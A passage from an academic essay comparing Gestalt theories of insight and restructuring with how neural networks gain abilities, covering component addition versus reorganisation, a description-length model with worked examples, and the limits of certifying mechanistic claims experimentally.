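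A defender can reply that the two descriptions cover different stretches of time. Ohlsson was describing what a person perceives at one moment. While the student saw the lines as sides of one triangle, the other ways of seeing them receded. The recoverability test compares what a learner can still do after the change with what it could do before. The reply is fair, but accepting it means that the surviving distinction is narrower than the Gestalt one and that some classic insights no longer count as reorganisation.

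### Restructuring that creates nothing new

Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, calls the Gestalt theory interesting but incomplete, because it never explained how a bad Gestalt turns into a better one. He proposes that how a person encodes a problem determines which of the operations they know will apply. In geometry, the operations are theorems, and encoding the same lines differently makes other theorems applicable, which opens a way out of an impasse.

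Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, ask why people get stuck on problems they eventually solve, since anyone who solves a problem was by definition competent to solve it. They propose that the first representation activates only some of what the person knows, and that a new representation spreads activation differently and may reach dormant knowledge. A person can reach a new representation by dropping an assumed constraint, as in the matchstick sums, or by breaking a familiar pattern into its parts. People easily see the numeral VII as V, I and I, but rarely see V as two sticks, so problems that require splitting V should be harder.

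On this account, a person can restructure a problem without acquiring anything. The closest counterpart in a network is often a shift between existing mechanisms, such as the opening of the colour gate in Löwe and colleagues' networks. Under the working definitions, such a shift is neither restructuring nor completion. Some theories of insight, however, describe something much closer to completion. Ohlsson cites James Greeno and a colleague, who proposed that people break an impasse by constructing a new operation. For example, a person may infer that a screwdriver can complete an electric circuit because it is made of metal, which conducts electricity.

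*Categories of insight and their correlates* reports that Ohlsson distinguished three types in 1992, and one of them is also an addition. The last column below gives the nearest outcome in a network for each type.

| Type | What happens to the representation | Nearest outcome in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | The solver adds information | Completion |
| Re-encoding | The same elements fall under other concepts | Restructuring, unless the old readouts still work |
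| Constraint relaxation | The solver drops a restriction | A shift between existing mechanisms |

According to the same source, Weisberg examined a sample of insight problems in 1996 and found the restructurings so varied that he doubted a single process could explain them. So a network that "restructured" in the psychologists' sense may still only have gained a missing component. The narrower definition used for networks separates these cases, but it is less closely connected to the research on people.

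### When adding a part moves the others

The argument against the distinction is based on how networks store and learn things. Features share dimensions, so a new feature usually overlaps with old ones. Gradient descent also adjusts nearly all the weights at every step. In the toy model of superposition, adding a fifth arrow forced the other four to move. If this is typical, every completion involves some restructuring, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two occurred.

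The premise is probably true of most networks, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The working definitions concern what explains the gain, and the old parts can move during a gain without contributing to it. Researchers can test for this by restoring the old parts to their earlier state while keeping the new one. If the ability remains, the old parts didn't need to move. The toy model loses the ability in this test, so the distinction disappears there, but only because the network has no spare dimension.

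A proposal about how concepts grow helps to show when room matters. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, suggests that a system should add a dimension to its representations only when this shortens the total description of its experience. The total has two terms, one for what the representation gets wrong and one for its size:

L(S) = Σ ‖u − Π_S u‖² + λ dim(S)

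Here S is the space of available representations, u is an experience written as a list of numbers, Π_S u is the closest point to u in S, and λ is the penalty for each dimension. In one of Amornbunchornvej's examples, the system has only the horizontal axis and has to represent the experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2). It can represent the 3 and the 1 but not the 4 and the 2, so the squared error is 4² + 2² = 20. Adding the vertical axis removes this error, so the system should add it if λ is below 20.

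Under this rule, evidence for a new dimension can build up gradually, but the system accepts the dimension only when the evidence passes the threshold, so completion would look sudden. However, the proposal considers only extensions that leave the old space intact, which rules out restructuring from the start. Suppose the system also has to represent an older experience, (5, 0), which its axis captures perfectly, and suppose it can turn that axis as well as add another.

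| Choice | Error | Dimensions | Total if λ = 5 | Total if λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old axis | 20 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| Add a second axis | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Turn the old axis by 31 degrees | 11.6 | 1 | 16.6 | 26.6 |

When the penalty per dimension, λ, is small, adding a dimension gives the shortest description. When λ is large, turning the old axis does, although the error on the older experience rises from 0 to 6.6. Under Amornbunchornvej's rule, the system would still add an axis at λ = 15, because the total is 30 with the new axis and 35 without it, and the rule does not include turning as an option. Without the older experience, turning the axis would cut the error to 0.13, and adding a dimension would hardly ever shorten the description. So completion should be more likely when a network has spare room and its training still includes the component tasks.

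This is an argument about what would be efficient. Amornbunchornvej doesn't claim that language models minimise such a total, and acknowledges that the result depends on how one encodes experience. For instance, if the second coordinate were measured in units twice as large, the two newer experiences would become (3, 2) and (1, 1). The error with the old axis would fall from 20 to 5, and at λ = 15 adding a second axis would no longer lower the total.

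Networks also differ in how much their parts interfere with one another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the researchers could display any hidden neuron's activity as an image. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

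In the evolved network, each concept tended to have one mechanism, and independent aspects of the picture stayed largely separate. In the trained network, a single concept was split across several disconnected pieces, and changing one aspect of the picture tended to change others. Adding a component to the first kind of network could leave the rest unchanged, but adding one to the second probably would not. Each of these networks represents a single image, so the comparison is only a rough analogy for large models. If it does carry over, whether reorganising can be distinguished from gaining a component will depend on the network.

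### Geometry, components and algorithm

When Wertheimer's pupil saw the triangle as half a square, three things changed at once: how the pupil related the lines to each other, what knowledge the pupil drew on, and how the pupil did the calculation. The word "restructuring" covered all three, which hardly mattered in studies of people because psychologists couldn't observe the changes separately.

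Saxe and colleagues' networks changed the geometry of their representations of old items merely by adding a direction. In Xu's models, different attention heads took over copying earlier text, but the algorithm stayed the same. In Singh and colleagues' networks, the algorithm changed while most of the machinery stayed. This evidence suggests that whether a network restructured should be asked separately of its geometry, its components and its algorithm, because the answers can differ for a single gain.

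Changes in components, geometry and algorithm aren't independent, since an algorithm can't change unless something in the weights or activations does. But many arrangements of components can carry out the same algorithm, so researchers can't infer a new algorithm from new components or a new geometry. A more serious problem is that, if Méloux and colleagues are right, a network may have no single algorithm, and then the question of whether its algorithm changed has no single answer. Researchers can still test two specified candidates against each other, as Singh and colleagues did.

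Splitting the distinction also has a drawback, because three separate descriptions of what changed don't explain why an ability appeared suddenly. The recoverability test helps here. Researchers can restore the old geometry, the old components or the old way of combining them, one at a time, and see which restoration removes the ability. Of the three positions, the split fits the results on networks best, and it keeps the test that defenders of the original distinction propose.

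### Levels of description

Even within one of these questions, the answer can depend on the level of description. Öllinger and Goel recount an experiment in which Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon asked participants whether 31 dominoes could cover a chessboard with two white squares removed. Almost nobody could tell, because there are far too many arrangements to try. The dominoes cannot cover the board, because each one covers one black and one white square, and the board has 32 black squares and only 30 white ones.

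The solver has replaced a search through arrangements with a count, which looks like restructuring at the level of the problem. At the level of the representation, the solver has added one feature, colour. Kaplan and Simon described the process as ordinary search, in which the solver looks for a better representation by noticing what stays constant across failed attempts. All three descriptions can be true of the same person at the same time.

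When a network gains one feature and, as a result, switches to another algorithm, it has gained a component at the level of features but reorganised at the level of algorithms. The distinction is still more than a choice of words, because once researchers fix the level, the answer depends on the network. If they ask about features, for example, they can test whether the old readouts still work.

### What a finite experiment can establish

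Researchers can run only a limited number of experiments on a network, which restricts the verdicts they can prove. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits for claims about how a system computes. They call a claim certifiable if a procedure can assert it while keeping the probability of a false assertion below a chosen level α, whatever the true mechanism is. This is possible only if the network lies at a positive information distance D* from every mechanism that would make the claim false. D* is roughly the average evidence per trial that the best experiments provide against the nearest of these mechanisms. Certification then takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials, or about 300 when α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01.

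Applied to completion, the theory implies that no number of experiments can prove that the old parts do exactly what they did before. A change of a millionth or a billionth in one part would make that claim false. Because the alternatives can be arbitrarily close to no change, D* is zero. Researchers can only prove that the parts changed by less than some tolerance, and the tolerance they choose affects how many trials they need. In the tests on circuits, the number of trials rose with the inverse square of the gap between a set's success rate and the threshold. If the same rule applied here and a part had changed by 1 point, a tolerance of 2 points would take 16 times as many trials as a tolerance of 5.

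Researchers can prove that a small set of heads is enough for a task by finding one set that works, but to prove that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every smaller set. He, Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven language models. Ruling out every head individually took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

Showing that some old part of a network changed its role is easier than showing that none did, so published results could come to overstate how often networks restructure. The difference is smaller for the full claim of restructuring, because that also requires showing that no added part explains the gain, and there are many possible parts to exclude.

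Thresholds can also produce changes that look like sudden reorganisation. The same researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to 100% accuracy at saying whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. They then searched each network for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, counting a set as sufficient if transplanting its activity succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In one network, the number fell from four to three between two checkpoints because the success rate of the best set of three units had gradually risen above 90%. The network's accuracy was 100% at both checkpoints. A researcher who tracked only the size of the circuit would have mistaken this gradual change for a sudden one.

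The distinction is still meaningful. We distinguish equal rods from unequal ones even though no measurement can prove that two rods have exactly the same length. A difference that is invisible to one experiment may also be obvious in another. The researchers built a recurrent system and a feed-forward one whose outputs at a particular delay were statistically identical for every input. No number of output tests at that delay could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

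### Impasse and the feeling of insight

The Gestalt idea of an impasse has no clear counterpart in a network so far. Knoblich and colleagues describe it as a state in which a person feels that they don't know what to do and stops any visible attempt at the problem. A network's loss may stay flat for a long time during training, which looks like an impasse from outside, but its weights keep changing, as they do during the long delay in grokking.

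Persistent failure has a counterpart in neural networks. Knoblich and colleagues regard dropping constraints as one of the mind's responses to it, and in Löwe and colleagues' networks, larger errors produced a stronger gradient on the closed gate. But a network can change without failing, because weight decay keeps altering its weights after it fits all its training data. This resembles what *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* calls fact-free learning, in which a learner improves its model without new information from outside.

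In a study by Jessica Fleck and Weisberg, discussed in Vallée-Tourangeau's *Insight, interactivity and materiality* (2014), some people restructured a problem without ever getting stuck, which gives psychologists a reason to separate restructuring from impasse. In that study, 67% of people restructured problems that came with objects to move, such as coins, compared with 18% for problems without objects. The problems with objects were different from those without, so the objects may not explain the whole difference. Vallée-Tourangeau argues that people often rearrange the world first and understand it afterwards, so research should start with changes in the world. A network that learns from a fixed set of examples can't rearrange those examples; only the researcher can.

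The felt "aha" is even less essential. Ormerod and Ross want the feeling of insight studied separately from the process that produces discoveries. They borrow the philosopher Ullin Place's term "phenomenological fallacy", which is roughly the mistake of assuming that whatever causes an experience shares its properties. If they are right, the lack of any known feeling in a network is no reason to deny that it can restructure.

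Restructuring doesn't have to lead to a solution. Ohlsson found ten restructurings in his recordings, about one per hour. In one, a student deliberately cut the figure along each diagonal in turn, found new pairs of triangles, and worked for twelve minutes without solving the problem. Another student suddenly saw a triangle she had overlooked and still failed. Networks may also reorganise their representations without performing better, and researchers who examine only the checkpoints around a jump in performance would miss it.
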